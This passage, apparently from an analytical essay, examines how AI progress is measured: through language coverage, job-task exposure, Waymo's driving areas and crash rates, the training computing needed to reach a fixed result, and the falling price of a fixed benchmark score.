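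Accuracy on a fixed set of languages changed much less than the number of languages covered. Keren and colleagues report character error rates, which are calculated like word error rates but count characters instead of words. On a test with 102 languages, the best version of Google's model had an error rate of 6.5%, MMS had 6.3% and Omnilingual ASR had 6.1%. From Google's model to Omnilingual ASR, the number of languages covered rose 16-fold, while the error rate fell by about 6% in relative terms.

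Whisper's count included many languages that it handled badly. On 81 of its languages, the large version had an average error rate of 22.6%, compared with 5.6% for Omnilingual ASR. On another collection, a smaller version of Whisper averaged 112%, or more errors than characters. But on eight languages with plenty of training data, the large version had a slightly lower error rate than Omnilingual ASR, 2.0% compared with 2.4%.

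Counting the languages a system covers requires deciding what counts as one language. Keren and colleagues started from an international list of language codes and kept languages that people speak and that have an established writing system. They left out very broad codes where they could. The code for Malay, for example, includes 36 other codes, among them Indonesian, so a researcher could count the group as one language or as dozens. Speakers who checked small samples of newly collected data in 206 languages also found some material labeled with the wrong code in 20 of them.

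Of the 1,570 languages in one of their evaluations, 1,237, or about 79%, had an error rate of 10% or less. A second breakdown, which excludes languages with less than half an hour of validation recordings, shows how much this depends on training data:

| Training data per language | Languages | Error rate below 10% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 | 95% |
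| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 | 36% |

The newly supported languages are probably mostly in the last row, where only about a third meet the limit. The limit is also lenient. If one character in ten is wrong and the errors fall at random, about 41% of five-letter words contain a mistake. Real errors cluster, so the true share would be lower. One of the main test sets, with 1,143 languages, comes from MMS, whose recordings are mostly religious, so good scores on it are weaker evidence about everyday conversation.

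The number of languages that meet the limit is still about 12 times Whisper's claimed total, which was counted without a limit. Most of the growth in coverage was therefore real, even though the headline figure of 1,600 languages is too high.

A fixed list of languages may soon stop making sense, as a fixed list did for vocabulary. One version of Omnilingual ASR can transcribe a language that was not in its training data if a speaker supplies a few recordings with transcripts. The results are worse than for languages it was trained on, so it is no longer obvious whether such a language counts as covered.

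In translation, the gap between claimed and useful coverage is wider. Meta's No Language Left Behind system reached 200 languages, and Google had experimented with up to 1,000 without building a lasting system. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a family of models that translate from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200 with what the team calls non-trivial performance. The models understand only a little over 400 languages "sufficiently well", up from about 200 previously. Claimed coverage therefore grew eightfold while the number of languages understood well only doubled, which is a third of the growth on a log scale.

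Translating into a rare language is harder than translating out of it. A model can often work out what a sentence means from its knowledge of related languages, but that knowledge isn't enough to write a correct sentence in the rare language. The number of languages a model can translate into also depends on its design. One of the two types that Alastruey and colleagues built translates into only about 250.

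They also describe their models as close to solving the understanding of all 1,600 languages, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 400. Part of the difficulty is that the models cover more languages than the tests do. Their largest purpose-built test set has 275 languages, and they had to use Bible translations to test about 1,560.

### Job tasks

Researchers who measure how much of people's work AI covers usually start with O*NET, a US database that splits each occupation into tasks. One task for computer systems engineers, for example, is to monitor a system to detect potential problems. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. It counted a task or type of activity as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. People familiar with language models made these judgements,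 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labelled the tasks separately.

The labels distinguish tasks that a model could speed up on its own from those that would need extra software built around it. Eloundou and colleagues then counted exposure in three ways. These are the results from the human labels:

| How tasks that need extra software count | Average exposure of an occupation | Occupations with at least half their tasks exposed |
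|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 14% | 2.3% |
| Half | 30% | 21.6% |
| Fully | 46% | 47.3% |

The number of highly exposed occupations rises 20-fold from the first row to the last, even though the labels stay the same. The averages also give an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental tasks, while the last column weights all tasks equally. Neither scheme accounts well for how important a task is. Eloundou and colleagues note that barbers are rated as fairly exposed, presumably because cutting hair is only one of their listed tasks.

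The labels are not very reliable. The human annotators and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a model alone could speed up a task. But each marked only about 15% of tasks this way, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. The human annotators mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to, and few had done the jobs they were labeling. Eloundou and colleagues doubt whether a list of tasks captures everything a job requires, because some skills are tacit and some tasks can't start until others are finished.

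Judged exposure is therefore a rough estimate of what AI might do. Because the 2023 labels stay fixed as models improve, it can't show progress unless someone repeats the labelling.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines these labels with records of what people use Claude for. Its measure, observed exposure, counts a task if Eloundou and colleagues labeled it feasible and it appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that Claude did in a fully automated way get full weight, and tasks where it assisted a person get half. Anthropic then averages the results across the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

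For computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 labels give an exposure of 94%, but observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of US workers are in occupations with none, such as cooks and lifeguards. Tasks that the labels rated as feasible accounted for 97% of Claude's use, but many other tasks with that rating, such as authorising drug refills, never appeared in the data. Anthropic suggests that legal limits, missing software or the need for human checks can keep such tasks out of the data even when a model could help. People may also be doing them with another company's AI.

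A count of job tasks can stall while models improve. Anthropic reported that people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of jobs in January 2025, and in 49% by November 2025. The second figure pools several samples, so a task that appeared once stays on the list, and some of the rise would have happened just from looking at more conversations. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the share had barely changed by February, even though the company had released two stronger models since the November sample. Nearly all the tasks in the new sample had appeared before, and the count would not rise if Claude did them better.

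Usage data also include any task someone tries, whether or not the result is any good. Anthropic's January report therefore introduced effective coverage, which adjusts for how often Claude succeeds, how often workers do the task and how long it takes. This made data entry keyers and radiologists look more affected, and teachers and software developers less. A similar adjustment for success cut Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on US productivity growth by a third or more, from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2. A weakness of the adjustment is that Claude judges whether each conversation succeeded.

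Full automation is a further step, because it requires that no person steer the work. In November 2025, 52% of conversations in Claude's consumer app were collaborative and 45% were automated. Even the automated conversations show only that Claude did a task, which may be a small part of somebody's job. Tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are closer to measuring automation because they grade finished pieces of professional work.

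Anthropic (2026) added a survey to its June report, asking roughly 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations and lower than the theoretical exposure. Answers below theoretical exposure are expected, since a model can halve the time a task takes without being able to do it alone. Answers may have exceeded observed exposure because the survey reached unusually heavy users. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

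Some outside evidence suggests that observed use is the more informative of the two main measures. Official US projections of job growth to 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of observed exposure, but have no such relationship with the 2023 labels alone. However, the relationship is slight and involves forecasts, not actual jobs.

### Driving areas

The places where a robotaxi company carries passengers are better evidence of ability than the languages a system covers. A company loses little by adding a language that its system handles badly, but if a driverless car can't handle a street, it may kill someone and the company may lose its permit. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, offered driverless rides in five cities in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A year later, Potter (2026) reported 15 metropolitan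 areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

A chart of the area where Waymo may drive would show a huge jump on 21 November 2025, although the cars drove no better than the day before. That day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) extended Waymo's permit to the whole San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo had no timetable for serving most of the new area.

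Ride counts measure use more directly. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports a rise from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, or about fivefold a year. But ride counts also depend on how many cars Waymo buys and how many people want a taxi.

Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers barely changed as its driverless mileage grew 38-fold. In December 2023, techyes (2023) reported Waymo's analysis of its first 7.1 million driverless miles, which found 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. According to Waymo, the total had passed 270 million miles by June 2026, and the reduction was 82%.

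The extra miles did provide much better evidence. The 2023 analysis estimated that Waymo had prevented 17 injuries, an 85% reduction. That implies about three injuries where about 20 were expected, so two or three more would have changed the result noticeably. The 2026 analysis estimates 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 where human drivers would have had over 1,000. Keeping the rate steady while expanding to new cities may also be an achievement, because the new streets could have been harder to drive.

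The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently reached similar results in a study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. These rates also depend on which crashes are counted. Companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers would never report, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have taken to the police. These made up 22% of the 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

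Waymo's overall crash rate also depends on how much it drives in each city. Its rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin, where it had driven few miles, its rate was 4% above the human rate. If Waymo moved cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall advantage could shrink without any change in the software. The comparison also favours Waymo in some ways. Half of its crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for people, and the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

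The study period included no freeway service. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June to fix the problem, and resumed the rides in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

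On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Freeway coverage fell from five metropolitan areas to none, while rides on city streets continued.

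Regulation and caution therefore caused the fall in coverage, but they were responses to a real weakness that did not appear in the crash statistics. Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not have counted as crashes. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page also compared its cars with human driving on surface streets only. However, coverage was a poor guide to when the weakness was present. It recovered in July, when Waymo believed it had fixed the problem, but the cars drove into another construction zone four months later.

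## The computing needed to reach a fixed result

Coverage indicators measure how much a system can do, but not what it took to build. The threshold method instead fixes one result, such as a certain accuracy at labelling photographs, and measures how much computing a developer needs to train a system that reaches it. This is equivalent to following the price-performance frontier at a fixed score, with training computing in place of price.

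This indicator is useful because it separates better methods from larger budgets, while record scores reflect both. A larger budget can't reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed result. Faster chips and lower prices can't either, because the computing is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) rather than hours or dollars.

### Early estimates

Grace wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) before most of today's data existed. Where possible, Grace took the overall improvement in a field and subtracted a rough allowance for faster hardware. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, with perhaps half of that coming from hardware.

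The rates varied widely between fields. Programs for mixed integer programming, which businesses use for planning and scheduling, had roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Programs for satisfiability problems, a type of logical puzzle, had improved by only 5% to 15% a year. Part of the difference is probably due to selection, since people had drawn attention to the first field because it had improved so much, while the second figure came from a regular competition. Grace trusted competition results more, but expected even good measurements to overstate the progress people care about, because developers work on whatever is being measured.

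In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied the threshold method to image recognition. Their fixed result was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 system that started the boom in neural networks, whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images. By May 2019, a system called EfficientNet could match that accuracy with a 44th of the computing, which means the requirement halved about every 15 months on average. It fell unevenly, almost halving in the 11 weeks between two systems released in 2017 after falling only 2.6-fold in the previous two and a half years.

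Other tasks gave faster rates over shorter periods. Translation from English to French needed 61 times less computing after three years, and a rerun of OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 needed five times less after three months. The Dota 2 figure works out to 625-fold a year, but one comparison over three months doesn't establish a trend. Hernandez and Brown had few data points and counted only the final training run, leaving out the experiments that led up to it.

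A more dramatic figure from the same period measures elapsed training time, which a developer can shorten by renting more or faster machines. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, a yearly survey from Stanford University, records that the time needed to train an image recogniser on rented computers fell from about three hours in October 2017 to 88 seconds in July 2019. That is a 123-fold drop, or nearly 16-fold a year. In October 2017, another entry had taken 13 days to reach the same accuracy as the three-hour entry. The 88-second run also used a different accuracy rule, counting only the system's first guess, so its time isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

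### Effective computing

For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Few of these models had reached exactly the same score, so instead of following one threshold they fitted an equation to all of them. It starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a model improves as it grows:

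L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text and equals the natural logarithm of the model's perplexity. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the amount of training text in tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Training takes about 6ND operations.

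Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data. After t years, a model with N parameters performs as if it had N × exp(g_N t), and its D training tokens count as D × exp(g_D t). Because computing is proportional to N times D, the growth rates g_N and g_D add, and the computing needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years.

Effective computing is actual computing multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If methods have become three times as efficient since some base year, a training run of 10²² operations counts as 3 × 10²² operations in base-year terms. Hernandez and Brown compared this to adjusting money for inflation.

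The computing needed to reach a fixed result halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Increases in computing still contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out later training in following instructions or reasoning.

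Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, has since updated the data and widened that interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The central figure is still about threefold.

The central figure may also be biased. The equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, but their methods differ, and developers choose their budgets knowing how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that if developers with better methods feel less need for data, the models with the most data will tend to have worse methods. Data will then look less useful than it is, and the estimate of β will be too low. The rate of progress in using data is the yearly improvement divided by β, so the estimate of that rate will be too high. If the developers with the most data also have the best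 methods, the bias runs the other way.

The evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimated how fast the computing needed falls. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, so ten times as much text shrinks the data term by 57%. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, which gives a reduction of only 9%. Taken at face value, the difference implies that they overstated the rate ninefold, and that the computing needed halves every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Still, the result depends heavily on β, which is hard to estimate from published models.

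### What experiments can account for

Another way to check the estimate is to rebuild the old methods and measure how much worse they are. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) does this for the main innovations since 2012, to try to account for a total gain of 22,000-fold, a figure taken from Ho and colleagues.

They started with a small Transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use, and replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. They didn't test better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or models that use only some of their parameters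 for each token. Adding published estimates for these three brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that some gains grow with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. This happens when the two designs have different scaling exponents. If the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is computing and b is larger than a, the new design's advantage grows as C^(1 − a/b). With a/b at 0.75, for example, 10,000 times as much computing makes the advantage ten times as large.

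Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| All other innovations | 2.6 |
| Total accounted for | 3,360 |
| Still unexplained | 6.5 |

The second row refers to a correction in 2022, when researchers found that they had been making models too big for the amount of training text. This mistake also wastes more computing as computing budgets grow. Together, the first two rows make up 88% of the explained gain on a log scale.

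The comparison with 22,000 is somewhat generous. Gundlach and colleagues' own total corresponds to 2.1-fold a year, against 2.8-fold for the estimate they were trying to explain. Over the full eleven years from 2012 to 2023, those rates would give totals about 26-fold apart, not 6.5-fold. The figure of 352 also depends on a very long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves have to hold for budgets more than 100,000 times larger. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so someone might find settings that make them perform better.

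The general point holds despite these doubts, and it is a problem for the indicator. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a simple example in which everyone switches to Transformers in 2018, invents nothing afterwards, and only trains larger models. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, Ho and colleagues' method will record a tenfold improvement in algorithms. That improvement would result from growth in spending, which the method was supposed to separate from progress in algorithms.

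The rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that all use the same methods but get larger each year. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but relative to a plainer Transformer it is always twofold, so the growth rate is zero. For the same reason, the direction of the comparison matters. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes the extra computing that old methods need to match a new model from the computing that new methods save in matching an old one. The first will be larger if the gains grow with scale.

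Small developers would then have gained much less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain over the decade at 10¹⁶ operations was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement they attribute to Moore's law.

Later experiments also found slow progress at small scale, but attributed more of it to data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained a model for each pair using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the computing needed 12-fold, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Using both cut it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold reduction expected if the two gains multiplied.

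Patel and Han think work on model design mattered mainly because it let developers use much larger budgets at all. Bigger training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. A fixed target that small models can reach doesn't measure this benefit.

### The dispute over catch-up

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a much faster rate than any of these. It uses the plain threshold method. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the first model to reach that score and then each later model that did so with less computing. A line through these models gives the yearly rate at which the computing needed for that score fell. From 2023 to 2025, the weighted average of these rates was about 60-fold a year and the median was 16-fold.

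MIRI calls this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can repeat a result once someone has achieved it. It should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the result is possible and can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. The computing used to train the large model doesn't count towards the small one's total. The estimate also includes some later training, which Ho and colleagues left out.

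In online discussion, one critic objected that the result came largely from two models with unusually inefficient training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Starting from a model that used an unusually large amount of computing exaggerates the fall, just as a high starting price does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3's level about a week later with far less computing, but algorithms are very unlikely to have improved that much in a week. In a similar example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the computing. At that rate, the computing needed would fall 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

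The researcher who made the estimate reran the analysis without the two models. The average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the specific claim was wrong but still had good reason to think the method unreliable. The rate was about twofold a year for one score and 30,000-fold for another. Newer models may also be better prepared for the particular benchmarks, and many of them reason at length before answering, which replaces some training computing with inference. The two forecasts of the next year's fall for one fixed score were fairly close, at about 20-fold from the researcher and 13-fold from the critic.

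The median is therefore much easier to defend than the headline figure of 60. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried a similar direct comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and got a median of about tenfold, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold. They considered it less reliable than their main estimate of sixfold, which came from a statistical model.

Even a correct catch-up rate is a poor measure of how fast typical methods are improving. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) splits the performance of 809 models into the effects of computing, methods shared across the industry, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model. Shared methods improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. Over the whole study period, the least computing needed to reach a certain low score fell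 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

Differences between models explain much of this gap. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile for efficiency got 41 times as much out of their computing as those at the 10th. A series that follows only the model that needs the least computing at each date selects exceptionally efficient models, and this effect grows with the number of models available. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to computing. The computing used to train the best model grew almost 5,000-fold in their data.

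Taking all this together, Epoch AI guesses that the computing needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The rate matters for some proposals for governing AI, which would monitor training runs above a certain amount of computing. *The Closing Window* (2026), which quotes estimates from threefold to 60-fold, warns that developers may soon be able to train dangerous models below any such limit. A model that needs exactly the limit today will need a 27th of it in three years if the computing needed falls threefold a year, and less than a 200,000th if it falls 60-fold.

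The rate of efficiency progress also affects whether AI systems that do AI research could set off self-sustaining acceleration without extra computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that this happened in 49% of simulations. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

### Abilities with no earlier cost

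A series of this kind can begin only when some system first reaches the chosen result. Hernandez and Brown's series starts with AlexNet, at a reduction factor of 1, so it leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier methods. Before 2012, the older methods might have needed more computing to reach that accuracy than anyone could ever supply. OpenAI suggested that such a breakthrough reduces the computing needed from an infeasible amount to a merely large one, and that new abilities probably account for more of the conceptual progress in AI than the later savings do.

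Some advances in language models are hard to express as savings in computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists training on human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, the use of images and sound, and the use of tools. One can ask how much more computing an older text-only model would need to match a newer one at arithmetic, but no amount would let it describe a photograph, because it can't take images as input. Distillation, by contrast, can cut the computing needed for a known result thirtyfold or more. This counts as very fast progress, even though it relies on a larger model that could already do the task.

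## The falling price of a fixed score

An analyst can also apply the threshold method to the price of running a model instead of the computing needed to train it. They choose a benchmark and a score, list every model that reaches that score, and record the lowest price among them at each date. They then fit a line to the logarithm of that price over time.

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks. One of their series starts from the 33% that the original GPT-4 scored on GPQA-Diamond:

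| Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line falls from about $53 to about 8 cents in 21 months, or 40-fold a year. The first and last prices alone give 27-fold a year. The two rates differ because the price fell unevenly. It dropped 46-fold between late February and early May 2024, then barely moved for seven months. The score is also easy to reach, since each question has four possible answers and guessing would get about 25%.

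### Price per token and price per task

Cottier and colleagues used prices per token, but customers want finished work, and models differ a lot in how many tokens they need for it. The Brooks Review's *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026) gives figures for the Intelligence Index, a set of nine tests run by Artificial Analysis. These three models had similar overall scores, between 57 and 61:

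| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | about 37,000 | $0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | about 26,000 | $0.78 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | about 48,000 | $0.72 |

Opus 5's tokens are 17% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it uses about 40% more of them, so a task costs 19% more. Kimi K3's tokens are half the price of Sol's, but a task costs only 7% less. These per-task costs are rough because The Brooks Review had to infer the number of tasks and left out input costs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), Opus 5 cost about twice as much per task as Sol.

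A company can cut one of its token prices and still release a model that costs more per task. Anthropic charged 75% less for cache writes, which store a prompt for reuse, on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. But Tom's Hardware reports that the average cost of a task rose from $3.14 to $3.69 because the new model's reasoning and answers cost more.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per completed task across the market had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Zhu's data cover thousands of models, whereas the threshold method follows only the cheapest model at each score, so the two measures can show different trends.

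The distinction matters less for Cottier and colleagues' own figures. None of the models that set the lowest prices in their series was a reasoning model, so the number of tokens per answer had less room to grow.

### Estimates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year

Cottier and colleagues built 21 series in all, and the yearly falls ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The slowest was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The fastest was on GPQA-Diamond, where the rate depended heavily on the score they held fixed. These are the rates implied by their fitted prices:

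| Score held fixed | First model to reach it | Length of series | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | 21 months | about 40-fold |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | 13 months | about 47-fold |
| 53% | GPT-4o | 7 months | nearly 900-fold |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7½ months | about 250-fold |

The technology for scoring 53% probably didn't improve so much faster than that for scoring 50%. The 53% series has only four models and ends with Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that cut the lowest price from $2.19 to 12 cents. Without Phi 4, the next two models to lower the price would have been DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the fitted rate would be about 150-fold. Cottier and colleagues warned that the fastest falls came from the most recent year of data and might not last.

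The measured rate of price decline can depend as much on the starting date as on the score. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* repeats a well-known figure from Stanford's AI Index, in which the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about 22-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues' MMLU data include the same two prices and show that OpenAI cut the price tenfold after only three months by releasing GPT-3.5 Turbo. Measured from that release, the price fell about 8-fold a year.

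Gundlach and colleagues found lower rates using models on the price-performance frontier and the cost of running a whole benchmark. Besides the 5.3-fold yearly fall on GPQA-Diamond, they found yearly falls of 11.7-fold on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. They summarize the results as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. The SWE-bench figure is based on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%.

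They give three reasons for the gap between their results and Cottier's: they counted the tokens each model used, they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data began later, in April 2024. The token count probably explains little of the gap, because there were few reasoning models to affect Cottier's series. The later start probably explains more, because by April 2024 the price of GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond had already fallen from $37.50 to 50 cents, and most of the decline was over.

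Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate technical progress from competition by looking at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Several companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The price of a fixed score from these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Dividing by 1.43 to allow for cheaper hardware leaves a fall of slightly over threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so using that more recent figure would hardly change the result.

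But the threefold figure applies only to models on the frontier. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than it should have fallen from cheaper hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers were optimising for other things, such as speed or abilities the benchmark doesn't test. That seems plausible, but it means a customer who picked an open-weight model for some other reason may have seen little of the improvement.

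The price of a fixed score has fallen faster in coding. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* analyzes WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The analysis tracks the cheapest model at every 5% step in accuracy, from 5% to 85%, and measures the average cost of a task over five calls to the model. Halving every two months is a 64-fold fall per year.

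The analysis repeats the exercise on another coding benchmark, Aider Polyglot, with three ways of fitting the line:

| Method | Halving time | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the errors in log price | 2.43 months | 31-fold |
| Minimise the distance to the line | 1.41 months | about 370-fold |
| Minimise the errors in time | 1.03 months | about 3,200-fold |

The three halving times would be equal if the points lay exactly on a line. In a simple regression, the ratio of the shortest halving time to the longest equals R², the share of the variation that the line explains, which would be about 0.42 here. Cottier and Gundlach both minimised the errors in price, the usual choice, which gives the slowest fall. The Aider data also cover a shorter period and lack many small, cheap models that could probably reach the lower scores, so the true fall at those scores may be faster.

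### Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold

The most thorough estimate so far comes from another Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), which found that the cost of a fixed score had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls roughly 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079).

Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the report, lists its five benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, AIME, the first three tiers of FrontierMath, and two sets of puzzles based on chess and other games. Emberson and Roodman took the cheapest model at each score and recorded both the number of tokens it used and their price. They also adjusted scores for guessing, so a score of 75% on GPQA-Diamond means 75% of the way from the 25% expected by chance to a perfect score, or 81.25% of questions right.

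Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the price of a fixed score fell 7- to 10-fold a year for the game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. These rates vary less between benchmarks than those in Cottier's data. They think coarser evidence supports a similar pace going back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

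Another estimate is more than twice as high. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* used Artificial Analysis's costs per task and found in August 2026 that the cost of a given level of ability had fallen to about a thirtieth in a year. Both estimates count the tokens that models use, so the difference must come from something else, such as the choice of tests or the shorter period.

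Roodman and Bye's main example is more extreme than either. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond, after the adjustment for guessing, for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. These rounded prices give a 750-fold fall, and Epoch AI's unrounded ones give 725-fold. A 725-fold fall over a full 18 months would be a factor of 725^(1/1.5), or about 81, a year. The actual period was slightly shorter, so the price fell at least 80-fold a year.

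### Why some scores get cheaper so much faster

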